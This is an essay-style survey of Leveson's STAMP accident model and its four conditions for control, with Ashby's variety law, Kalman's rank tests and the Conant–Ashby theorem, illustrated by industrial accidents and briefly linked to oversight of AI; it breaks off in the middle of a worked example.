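# The four conditions for controlling a process, STAMP's control flaws and the oversight of advanced AI

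## Accidents as failures of control, and the four conditions

STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In STAMP, an accident happens because whatever should have kept a process within safe limits did not, whereas older theories trace accidents to failed parts. Such a limit is called a safety constraint, and the person, machine or organisation that acts on the process to enforce it is called a controller.

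According to STAMP, a controller needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry know the theory mostly through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method that grew out of it. But the controlled process can be a company as well as a valve or a factory, and the controller can be a legislature, so the same four conditions apply to the people and institutions that oversee advanced AI.

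### Why Leveson gave up the chain of events

Safety engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events in which one part fails, that failure causes another, and the last failure causes the loss. They therefore try to break the chain with more reliable parts, spares that take over from broken ones, or barriers between one failure and the next.

One problem with the chain of events is that the investigator chooses where it starts and what links the events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and then typed R, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between those two events. They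 include the pilot's failure to check the change of course, a chart whose symbols did not match the computer's, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each one fully explains the sequence, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot's failure to check.

The causes of an accident can long predate the event that triggers it, as in the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A chain of events could start with the maintenance worker who left out a disk while washing pipes. But by then the company had switched off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce to cut costs, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. Leveson thinks another mistake would have triggered the accident if this one had not.

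An accident can happen even when no component fails. Leveson's standard example is a chemical reactor in England, which the safety engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the program should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The program sounded the alarm and froze the settings, as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the program had only begun to increase the flow of water. The water flow stayed low, so the reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

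More reliable parts would not have prevented this accident, because every part did its job. The plant lacked a constraint on how the parts worked together. Leveson states this constraint as a requirement that the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. (Some water was already flowing, so the rule has to mean *enough* water.) She therefore separates safety from reliability. An engineer can measure on a test bench how reliably a valve meets its specification, but can't judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. This is because safety is an emergent property, which exists only at the level of the whole system.

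Software makes such accidents more common. A program does not wear out or break like a physical part. It does what its developers intended in a situation where that turns out to be dangerous, and adding a duplicate does not help much. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software to protect against software errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra system that managed the duplication, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

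Leveson still makes the same case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), using the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. A protection system then closed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, which also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Every safety device worked as designed until the reactor burst. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

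STAMP still treats component failures as one of several ways a process can break its constraints. There is little evidence on whether analysts who use STAMP find more hazards. Leveson concedes that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, which looks for deviations from intended operation. In the comparison she rates highest, at a fertilizer plant, an expert HAZOP team drew up 436 actions but missed a valve requirement, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The researchers counted gaps in the HAZOP results as the main difference between the two methods. However, the study covers a single plant, and Leveson is assessing her own method.

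### One control loop

The smallest example in Leveson's book is a thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, and the room is the process it controls. If someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C, that temperature is the set point, the value at which the controller has to hold the process. A thermometer is the sensor, and the heating element is the actuator, which carries out the thermostat's commands. An open window is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point.

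The thermostat itself contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model represents how the room works and what state it is in, which here means the latest temperature and the fact that heating raises it. The control algorithm is the rule for choosing a command. Here, the rule is to switch the heating on below 20 °C and off at 20 °C.

When someone opens the window, the room cools to 18 °C, the thermometer sends the new reading, and the temperature in the process model changes from 20 to 18. The control algorithm compares 18 with the set point, and the thermostat switches the heating on. As the room warms, new readings update the model until it returns to 20 and the heating goes off. These readings are the feedback that makes the arrangement a loop.

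The room affects the controller's commands only through the controller's model of it. If a lamp heats the thermometer, the temperature in the model may be 23 °C when the room is at 15 °C. The heating then stays off and the people in the room get cold, even though the sensor, actuator and algorithm all work. Moerdijk was the same kind of accident on a larger scale.

Delays make every control loop harder to manage. The heating element may take a while to respond to a command (dead time), the room takes longer to warm up (time constant), and the thermometer may report only at intervals (feedback delay). A thermostat that doesn't allow for these delays will keep heating when enough warmth is already on its way. Leveson notes that delays limit how fast and how far any controller can counter a disturbance, and that a controller may have to infer delays it cannot observe directly.

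Larger controllers need larger models, and the model for air traffic control has a great many variables. Leveson holds that a model contains the same types of information whether it is in software or in a person's head: the relationships that must hold among the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change. People who supervise an automated controller also need a model of the automation. The pilots at Cali had a wrong one because they did not know how the flight computer labelled its beacons. Operators now spend more time watching automation than controlling the process directly, and Leveson expects the introduction of AI into process control to worsen the problems this creates.

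The goal of a control loop can be a set point or a safety constraint. In a heating system, the set point is the twenty degrees the occupants want, and a safety constraint would be that the element must never get hot enough to set fire to the wall. In a plant, one controller often has to reach a set point while respecting a safety constraint, and STAMP is concerned with the constraints.

### From one loop to a control structure

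Control loops can be stacked in levels. The thermostat controls the heater, a building manager controls the thermostat, and a housing authority may control the manager. Each controller constrains the level below and receives feedback about whether the constraints hold. Leveson calls this arrangement a safety control structure.

Her general diagram for an American industry has the legislature at the top. The next level down contains regulatory agencies, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations, followed by company management, then project or operations managers, and finally the operators, automated controllers and physical process. The diagram shows two of these hierarchies side by side, one for developing the system and one for operating it, because an aircraft maker, for example, controls an aircraft's design but not how an airline flies it. Laws, standards, certificates, company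 policies and work instructions pass down each hierarchy, while information comes back up through test reports, audits, incident reports, hearings, whistleblower complaints and news of accidents. The maker also has to tell the airline what assumptions the safety analysis relied on, and the airline has to tell the maker how the aircraft performs.

Leveson works through a real structure of this kind, which should have kept *E. coli* bacteria out of the drinking water of a small town in Ontario, Canada. Its two system constraints were that nothing must compromise water quality and that, if something did, public health measures must reduce people's exposure. The local utility had to add enough chlorine and then measure how much remained. The province had to set up and fund regulators and check that they did their work. The federal government had to ensure that a national public health system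 functioned. Feedback came from chlorine residue, which gives a quick hint of contamination, and from laboratory analysis of water samples, which is more accurate but slower.

Delays grow towards the top of the structure. Standards can take years to write, and by then the technology may have changed. A common solution is to delegate control to the lower levels, which get their information sooner. Delegation works only if the upper level still finds out what the lower one is doing, which did not happen at Moerdijk. Dutch regulators, partly because they lacked resources, left it to the operators of dangerous plants to identify their own shortcomings. At the annual inspection, they made a few spot checks and confirmed that the company had the right documents. According to Leveson, they either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

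Control in this broad sense does not always involve an active controller. Leveson's book gives the example of a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door so that opening it cuts the power. The design enforces the constraint without a sensor, a command or a process model. The four conditions apply to active control, where something has to detect a danger and respond in time. Passive devices appeal to engineers largely because they don't have to meet these conditions, although the designer of the door still had to understand the circuit.

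### The four conditions in two wordings

Leveson listed the four conditions in 2004 without naming them. In her 2011 book she kept the order and almost all of the wording, named each condition, and added that in engineering, actuators carry out the actions and sensors do the observing. A later chapter assigns each condition to a part of STAMP.

| Name in 2011 | Wording in 2004 | Part of STAMP | In the thermostat |
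|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | 1. "The controller must have a goal or goals" | Safety constraints | The set point |
| Action condition | 2. "The controller must be able to affect the state of the system" | Downward control channels | Commands to the heating element |
| Model condition | 3. "The controller must be (or contain) a model of the system" | Process models | The stored temperature and the effect of heating |
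| Observability condition | 4. "The controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system" | Upward feedback channels | Readings from the thermometer |

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, a study that draws on experience in the nuclear industry, take the exact meaning of "state" from control theory. Let *u* be the inputs to a system, *y* its observed outputs and *x* its state. The state *x*₀ at a time *t*₀ is the information needed, together with the inputs *u*(*t*) from *t*₀ onwards, to determine all the future outputs *y*(*t*). It sums up everything in the system's past that still matters for its future. Safety constraints divide the possible states into safe and unsafe regions, and a controller has to keep the system in a safe region or bring it back to one. To do this, the controller needs to know only the safety-relevant state, the variables that determine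 whether the process is about to break a constraint. Wahlström and Rollenhagen regard identifying these variables as one of the crucial tasks in controlling safety.

Accidents show why the list treats observing and modelling as separate conditions. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator showed operators that a valve had moved as commanded when it had not, because the indicator was wired to detect whether power had reached the valve, not the valve's position. This defect of observation left the operators with a false model. At Moerdijk there were too few temperature sensors, but the belief that the catalyst could not react predated any reading, and better readings alone would not have corrected it beforehand. Leveson gives the model condition particular weight because she finds that wrong process models usually explain the accidents in which every part works. For example,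 the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the doors of the car deck were shut.

Leveson's boundaries between the conditions are not entirely clear. In her thermostat example, she puts the set point in the process model, next to the current temperature, although the set point is also the goal. A thermostat with the wrong set point could therefore violate either the goal condition or the model condition.

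### Where the list comes from

In 2004 Leveson credited the four conditions to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a 1956 book by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. For the model condition, she also cited a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ashby offered a theorem that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

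The reference to Ashby's book gives no page or chapter. Ashby's preface says that the first part covers stability, feedback and the "Black Box", a system only partly open to observation, and that the second covers information and its coding. One could plainly assemble a list like Leveson's from these topics, but they do not establish that Ashby did so, and for the model condition Leveson relies on a paper published fourteen years later. Other readers did find something like that condition in the 1956 book. *An approach for understanding learning and decision making in complex dynamic systems* (Elg, 1996) appeals to Ashby's principle of requisite variety (roughly, that complex systems need complex control) and concludes that a decision maker also needs a correct representation of the system, but it does not list four conditions either.

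The source of the names is harder to trace. A plausible one is the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who published "Dynamic decision making: Human control of complex systems" in 1992. Brehmer studied how people manage a situation that keeps changing while they act on it, and researchers in that field think in terms of control theory. Elg, also a psychologist in Sweden, cites Brehmer for the claim that a correct model matters most in reaching a correct decision. Human-factors researchers who study train traffic controllers use a scheme of goals, mental models, observability and controllability, which they relate to both control theory and dynamic decision making.

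Leveson cites Brehmer's article in 2004, but for the idea that an operator's decisions belong to a continuous task of control, and she does not connect it with the four conditions. The list of conditions in her book does not cite Brehmer either. It cites reference 10 in a bibliography that appears to be alphabetical, with Bertalanffy at 21 and Checkland at 36, so number 10 must come well before Brehmer and would fit Ashby. Leveson's own references therefore lead back to Ashby for the ideas, and it remains a guess, though a good one, that her names for the conditions came from Brehmer.

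The conditions do not depend on their origin. Wahlström and Rollenhagen present nearly the same four as general requirements for control, without crediting anyone: a system model that can predict the outcomes of actions, observability, controllability, and a preference relation. They call the four necessary for successful control but do not call them sufficient for safety, since one can always argue that some unknown sequence of events would still lead to an accident. Their preference relation replaces Leveson's goal and is a weaker requirement, because the controller needs only a way to tell desired outcomes from undesired ones, not a target value.

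## What the goal, action and observability conditions require

### Set points and safety constraints

A controller does well at a set point if it stays close to a single value most of the time, but a safety constraint has to hold all of the time. Suppose *y*(*t*) is the temperature of a reactor at time *t*. With a set point of 80 °C, the controller tries to keep *y*(*t*) − 80 close to zero. With a safety constraint of 120 °C, it has to ensure that *y*(*t*) < 120 for every *t*. Running two degrees too cold for an hour may lose a little product, but one minute above 120 °C may burst the reactor, even if its average temperature that day was close to 80 °C.

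Leveson also distinguishes requirements, which follow from an organisation's mission, from constraints, which limit how the organisation may pursue it. A chemical plant's requirement is to make chemicals, and one of its constraints is that it must not expose bystanders to toxins. Constraints alone give a controller no reason to act, because a plant that never starts up satisfies all of them. Leveson gives the example of a nuclear bomb, where the surest protection against accidental detonation is not to build it.

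The controller of the English batch reactor that overheated after a gearbox alarm had a goal, but the goal left out a necessary requirement, that cooling water be flowing before the catalyst went in. The program also had a cautious rule for emergencies, which was to leave every setting as it was and sound the alarm if any fault occurred. This rule makes sense in a plant that is running steadily, since settings that were safe a minute ago are probably still safe. But in this reactor the catalyst was already in and the water flow was still rising, so the program froze a combination of settings that nobody would have chosen to hold. The software did not fail in the engineering sense, because it did what its specification required.

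Leveson derives the missing requirement from the top down. The system-level constraint is that the reactor's temperature must stay below a certain level. The designers decide to remove the heat with a water-cooled condenser, which adds the constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. They then decide that software will operate the valves, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Someone has to redo this derivation whenever the design changes. For example, if a mechanical interlock connected the valves, the software might not need the rule.

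The rule about open valves is also looser than the constraint it is meant to enforce, because a trickle of water satisfies it. If the program had waited for full flow before adding any catalyst, freezing the settings would have left the reactor with full cooling no matter when the fault occurred.

### Conflicting goals

Most controllers have several goals, some of which conflict. Air traffic controllers have to move as many aircraft as possible and also keep them apart. Flying aircraft closer together lets more of them through but leaves less room for error. Whoever sets a minimum separation makes this trade-off in advance and turns it into an order of priority. Controllers must first keep aircraft at least that far apart, and may then fit in as many as they can.

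Safety constraints can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere if passengers have to escape. Designers could resolve the conflict by having the doors open only if the train has stopped and is either at a platform or in an emergency. The door controller would then have to detect emergencies, which it cannot do from the train's speed and position. Resolving a conflict between goals can therefore increase what a controller has to observe.

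In organisations, the people who set the goals are often not the ones who make the trade-offs. Leveson argues that managers who delegate decisions and judge their staff by objectives must state explicitly what matters and how much, and make sure that everyone who makes decisions knows this. Investigators partly blamed several aerospace accidents on a badly handled move from close supervision to this looser style of management.

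A constraint can also have nobody responsible for enforcing it. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, different people made decisions about the ship's design, harbour, cargo, passengers and timetable. Each decided sensibly on the information they had, but none knew how their decisions would combine.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The action condition requires that a controller can affect the state of the process. But having one way to act is not enough if the process can go wrong in more ways than that action can correct. Ashby's law of requisite variety states this precisely, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. He describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome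 is acceptable.

The law rests on the assumption that no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table, so if the regulator always gives the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Ashby adds this assumption to exclude games that are too easy, in which one response can deal with several disturbances.

Suppose a dial has twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, and a pointer that starts at 0. Each of twelve possible disturbances leaves the pointer at a different position. The regulator can then turn the pointer back by zero, one or two positions. The table below shows where the pointer ends up, with disturbances across the top.

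| Disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 | 11 |
| Turn back 1 | 11 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 |
| Turn back 2 | 10 | 11 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** |

Under any one response, the twelve disturbances give twelve different outcomes, so the assumption holds. Each outcome appears at most once per response, and so at most three times in the whole table. If 0 is the only safe position, the regulator can hold the pointer there for only three of the twelve disturbances (0, 1 and 2). Since the regulator can produce any given outcome for at most three disturbances, any strategy for all twelve must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. The bold entries show a strategy that achieves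 this minimum, with the pointer always ending at 0, 3, 6 or 9.

In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there are at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, as *V*ₒ ≥ *V*_D − *V*_R, where these are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. For the dial, the minimum is about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If the disturbances stay the same, only giving the regulator more responses can lower this minimum. In Ashby's everyday example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in brightness and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get twenty equally good negatives.

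A safety constraint usually demands less variety than a set point, because it permits a range of states. Suppose that positions 0 to 3 on the dial are all safe. The same three responses can then handle six disturbances, 0 to 5, instead of three. Ashby covers such cases with a weaker version of the law. If the same outcome can occur up to *k* times under one response, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). Divide the dial into three ranges of four positions and treat each range as one outcome, so that *k* = 4. The minimum is then 12 ÷ (4 × 3) = 1, and the law no longer rules out perfect regulation. But a regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them, and this one still cannot regulate perfectly, because from position 8 it can move the pointer back only as far as 6.

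The regulator in Ashby's game knows the disturbance before it responds, but a real regulator has to find out what it is. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, which gives 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Complete regulation is therefore impossible if every enemy manoeuvre needs its own reply. Many manoeuvres probably need no reply, or can share one, so an actual general might need far less capacity.

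### Controllability and observability

Ashby's law is about the number of possibilities, so it doesn't specify what a particular control action can change or what a particular sensor can reveal. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman addressed both questions for linear systems, in which the next state and the outputs are weighted sums of the present state variables and inputs. Kalman calls a state controllable if some input can take the system from that state to zero in a finite time, where zero stands for the desired state. The system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out its state from the outputs over a finite time.

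Both properties depend on whether a set of linear equations has a solution, as the lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* explain, and engineers can check this from the rank of a matrix. The rank is the number of independent rows, meaning rows that are not weighted sums of the others. (Counting independent columns gives the same number.) Suppose a system has *n* state variables and changes in steps:

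*x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*)

Here *x* is the state, *u* the input and *y* the output. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the input affects it, and *C* what the sensors measure. The system is observable if the matrix with rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*. When *A* has an inverse, the system is completely controllable if the matrix with columns *B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* has rank *n*.

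For example, the state of a trolley on a frictionless track consists of its position and speed. Every second, the position increases by the speed and the speed stays the same, so *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The table shows the tests applied to two sensors and two inputs.

| Sensor or input | Matrix for the test | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor, *C* = (1, 0) | Rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | Reveals position and speed |
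| Speed sensor, *C* = (0, 1) | Rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 | Never reveals position |
| Input to speed, *B* = (0, 1) | Columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | Steers position and speed |
| Input to position, *B* = (1, 0) | Columns (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | Never changes speed |

If the position sensor reads 10 metres and, a second later, 13 metres, the trolley must be moving at 3 metres a second, so two readings are enough to give both position and speed. A speed sensor would keep reading 3 metres a second for as long as the trolley rolled, whether it had started at 10 metres or at 1,000. Someone could work out the position by adding up the speeds, but only if they knew the starting point from another source.

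Suppose a controller wants to bring the trolley from position 10 and speed 3 to rest at position 0. If it can change the speed, it needs two steps. It first subtracts 16 from the speed, which leaves the trolley at position 13 with a speed of −13. A second later the trolley is at 0, and the controller adds 13 to the speed to stop it. If the controller can change only the position, as though someone kept lifting the trolley and putting it down elsewhere, the speed stays at 3. The controller can still keep the trolley at position 10 by moving it back three metres every second, so it could enforce a constraint on position but not one on speed. A controller needs to be able to steer only the variables that the safety constraints depend on.

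In Kalman's example of an uncontrollable system, two identical units receive the same input and only the sum of their outputs can be observed. Two identical rooms that share one heating command would behave this way. The thermostat can hold their average temperature at 20 °C while one room is at 25 °C and the other at 15 °C, but it can neither detect nor correct the difference.

Testing a system from outside will not reveal such hidden parts. Gilbert (1963) pointed out that an unobservable system can behave in ways that nobody can discover from the available outputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. An engineer who adjusted the trolley's speed and measured nothing else would find a simple one-variable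 system that responded perfectly, and would learn nothing about how close the trolley was to the end of the track.

A system that passes the rank tests can still be unsafe to control, because the tests don't account for measurement errors or how strong the input has to be. If each position reading can be wrong by one metre, the speed that the controller calculates from two readings can be wrong by two metres a second. And if the controller can change the trolley's speed by at most 1 at each step, it needs eleven steps instead of two to bring the trolley to rest at 0. The trolley rolls as far as position 16 on the way, so it will crash if the track ends at 15. This can happen even though the system is completely controllable, because controllability only requires that the controller can eventually reach a state, while a safety constraint applies to every state along the way.

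### Acting in time

The three kinds of delay in a control loop can add up even when every part works. Suppose a room warms by half a degree a minute while the heating is on. The thermometer reports every four minutes, and the heating element gives off heat for two minutes after the thermostat switches it off. If the room passes its target of 20 °C just after a reading, the next reading comes about four minutes later, when the room is at 22 °C. The thermostat then switches the element off, but the room warms by another degree. Of the three degrees of overshoot, two come from the feedback delay and one from the element's dead time. The room's time constant determines how long it then takes to cool down.

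Leveson, drawing on Brehmer, explains that a controller needs different models to cope with different delays. Dead time and time constants require it to predict when the process will need an action, and to act before the need arises. Feedback delay requires it to predict when an earlier action has taken effect, because otherwise it may repeat an action that has already worked.

The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS II has to deal with all of these delays. It calculates the distance to another aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time, so the measured positions it uses may be late or inaccurate. Its main actuator is the pilot, who takes time to react to the advice and may not follow it. The aircraft then takes time to climb or descend. TCAS therefore has to warn the pilot while the other aircraft is still far enough away to allow for these delays.

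Delay is most dangerous when a deviation grows by itself. Suppose a deviation doubles at every step, and a controller can subtract at most 1 after each doubling. If the deviation starts at 0.9, it goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the controller can then bring it to zero. If it starts at 1.1, it goes to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 and keeps growing, even though the controller subtracts the full 1 each time. Kalman gives the general result that when the input to a linear system is limited, a controller can bring the unstable part back to zero only from a bounded set of states.

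A delay makes this set smaller. If feedback reaches the controller one step late, the deviation has already doubled, so the controller can recover only if the deviation started below 0.5. Each further step of delay halves this limit. A controller with slow feedback therefore has to intervene while the deviation still looks harmless, or keep the process further from danger.

Leveson adds that in organisations that delegate control to shorten the delay, the lower levels may have to supplement or adapt the rules from above when technology changes quickly, because those rules describe an earlier situation. But people who change the rules they work under may also weaken them.

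### The valve indicator at Three Mile Island

When a controller can neither predict a disturbance nor rely on the process to absorb it, it can respond only as well as it can detect the disturbance. Leveson states a broader version as a basic principle, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Taken literally, this is too strong. A process that settles down by itself may need no measurement, and a controller with an accurate model can do without it for a while, as when someone works out the trolley's position from its starting point and speed.

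The valve indicator at Three Mile Island was a measuring channel that carried a signal but did not show whether the valve was open or closed. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, one of the plant's reactors lost its normal supply of feedwater. The turbine shut down, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened as designed to let the pressure out, and the reactor shut itself down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. A light in the control room showed that the power that had opened the valve was off, but the valve had stuck open. According to BTW Media, a trade publication, coolant escaped for about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until operators closed a second valve further along the pipe.

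At Three Mile Island, a valve opened automatically, and the operators wrongly believed it had then closed. Leveson's paper and book both give a slightly different version, in which the operators command a valve to open and receive false feedback that it has opened, but the lesson about feedback is the same.

The light correctly showed the command, which was a good guide to the valve's position while the valve obeyed its commands. Once the valve stuck, the light gave the same reading whether the valve was open or shut. The light was therefore useful only while the valve worked, even though the plant had installed it after this valve had stuck open a year earlier.

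The operators had other evidence. BTW Media lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump that was filling, and falling pressure in the cooling system. Together these signs pointed to a leak, so someone with a good model of the plant and time to think could probably have worked out that the valve was open. But more than a hundred alarms went off early on, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. Some key instruments were on the back of the control panel, others went off their scales, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators trusted the light and also feared that the system was filling with water, so they cut the flow of emergency coolant from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor core was left uncovered.

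Kalman's definition of observability requires only that the outputs be enough to determine the state. It assumes an observer who has the right model and can process every reading at once. Plant operators also need the important readings to reach them in time and in a form they can interpret. The operators at Three Mile Island met the action condition, since the second valve was available throughout and stopped the leak as soon as they closed it.

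Older machines sometimes gave better feedback that nobody had designed. Leveson describes the gauge in the cab of a train, whose needle flickered with small changes in pressure. The driver could tell from the flicker that the engine valves were opening and closing, that the gauge was connected and that its needle was free to move. Operators lost such clues when electrical controls allowed them to work at a distance from the process. Designers then had to decide in advance what operators would need to know, and designers are unlikely to provide a display for a situation they have not foreseen. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* had no display for the position of the bow doors, and the captain could not see them from the wheelhouse.

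### What the theorems leave for organisations

Kalman's theorems apply to linear systems with a fixed number of state variables, assumptions he describes as "very restrictive but standard". In 1960 he knew of only fragmentary results for nonlinear systems. Mathematicians have since extended controllability and observability to such systems, often with tests that hold only near a given state. Engineers rely on linear models of aircraft and chemical plants because the models are good approximations for small deviations from normal operation. Accidents often involve large deviations, for which the approximation may no longer hold.

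Ashby's law does not require linearity. Ashby stresses that it does not depend on experiment or on the properties of matter, because it concerns only how entries can be arranged in a table. No invention can refute it. But to apply it, someone must be able to write down the table, with every disturbance, response and outcome, and know how often one response works for several disturbances. Nobody could do this for a chemical company, though it is easy for a dial.

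Ashby nevertheless applied the law to society. He asked how far a dictator can control a country, and answered that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was exactly one man-power, though he added that the future would have to test this. But in his own analysis of control, someone who sets the targets of an obedient and perfect regulator has complete control over the outcome without dealing with a single disturbance. This suggests that a dictator with obedient and capable officials could control far more than one person could handle alone, but the dictator would also have to keep the officials obedient and find out what they are doing. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applying the law to institutions and whole nations "more art than science".

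The impossibility arguments apply to organisations better than the guarantees do. If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same reports, nobody who relies on those reports alone can respond differently to the two, whether or not the system is linear. The Dutch inspectors who confirmed that Shell's plant at Moerdijk had the right documents were in this position, since the documents would have looked the same whether or not the staff followed them. Similarly, an authority that can only issue a fine or do nothing has two responses, however many things can go wrong. Whether two are too few depends on how many of those things the same fine would deter. The argument that people cannot control an AI system with more possible behaviours than they have responses likewise depends on how many of those behaviours a single response can deal with.

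There is no comparable way to show that an organisation's controls are sufficient. If the trolley's matrices have full rank, an engineer knows that a position sensor will reveal its speed. For a company, nobody has a reliable equivalent of the matrix *A*, and the equivalent of *C* may change. Unlike the trolley, a company can also respond to being observed. If it expects an inspection, it can tidy up beforehand and choose which records to offer, so what the inspectors see depends partly on what the company thinks they will look for.

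## What the model condition requires, and whether it has been proved

### What a process model contains

Even with complete and accurate readings, a controller needs a process model to interpret them, predict the effects of its actions, and decide what to do. Leveson requires this model to contain the relations among the variables, the current state, and the ways the state can change.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in December 1999, had a process model with all three. The required relation was that the descent engines run until the spacecraft touched the ground and then switch off. The current state was either "descending" or "landed", and it could change only at touchdown. The lander sent no data on the way down, so investigators had to infer what went wrong. They thought it most likely that the touchdown sensors in the legs produced a brief false signal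 when the legs unfolded, high above the surface, which the software treated as a landing, switching off the engines about 40 metres up.

The software's rule of stopping the engines after a landing was right, but its model had the wrong current state. A fuller account in the model of how the state can change might have prevented this error. A spacecraft cannot drop more than a kilometre in an instant, so software that compared the landing signal with the altitude could have rejected the signal.

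Controllers higher up need models too. The manager of an oil refinery may need to know the condition of the safety equipment, how well trained the staff are and how closely they follow the safety rules. The chief executive of the oil company needs less detail about each refinery but a broader view of all of them. Developers need a model of their own work as well as of the product. A typing error on a data tape for the attitude control software led to the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and its Milstar satellite. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was.

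No model is complete, so Leveson's standard depends on what the model is for. The model should be complete enough that a controller who relies on it breaks no safety constraint. The lander's software, for example, needed a model of the noise from its own legs but not of Martian geology.

All this describes a good model but doesn't establish that every controller needs one. Leveson based that claim on a mathematical theorem in 2004.

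### The Conant–Ashby theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that designing a regulator requires building a model, which engineers had regarded as only one of several methods. They thought the proof would also be the basis for a theoretical neurology, because a brain that regulates successfully would have to model its surroundings. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024).

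The theorem is about a single act of regulation. An event *s* occurs in the system, the regulator gives a response *r*, and the two together determine the outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). At an airport, *s* might be the positions of the aircraft, *r* the instructions from the control tower, and *z* whether everyone lands safely. Each event has a fixed probability *p*(*s*). A regulator is described by *p*(*r*|*s*), the probability that it gives response *r* when event *s* occurs.

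Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy to a measure of distance from a target because it also works when people can only sort the outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

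Suppose a system has two equally likely events, and the regulator has two responses:

| Response | Outcome in *s*₁ | Outcome in *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | *a* | *b* |
| *r*₂ | *b* | *a* |

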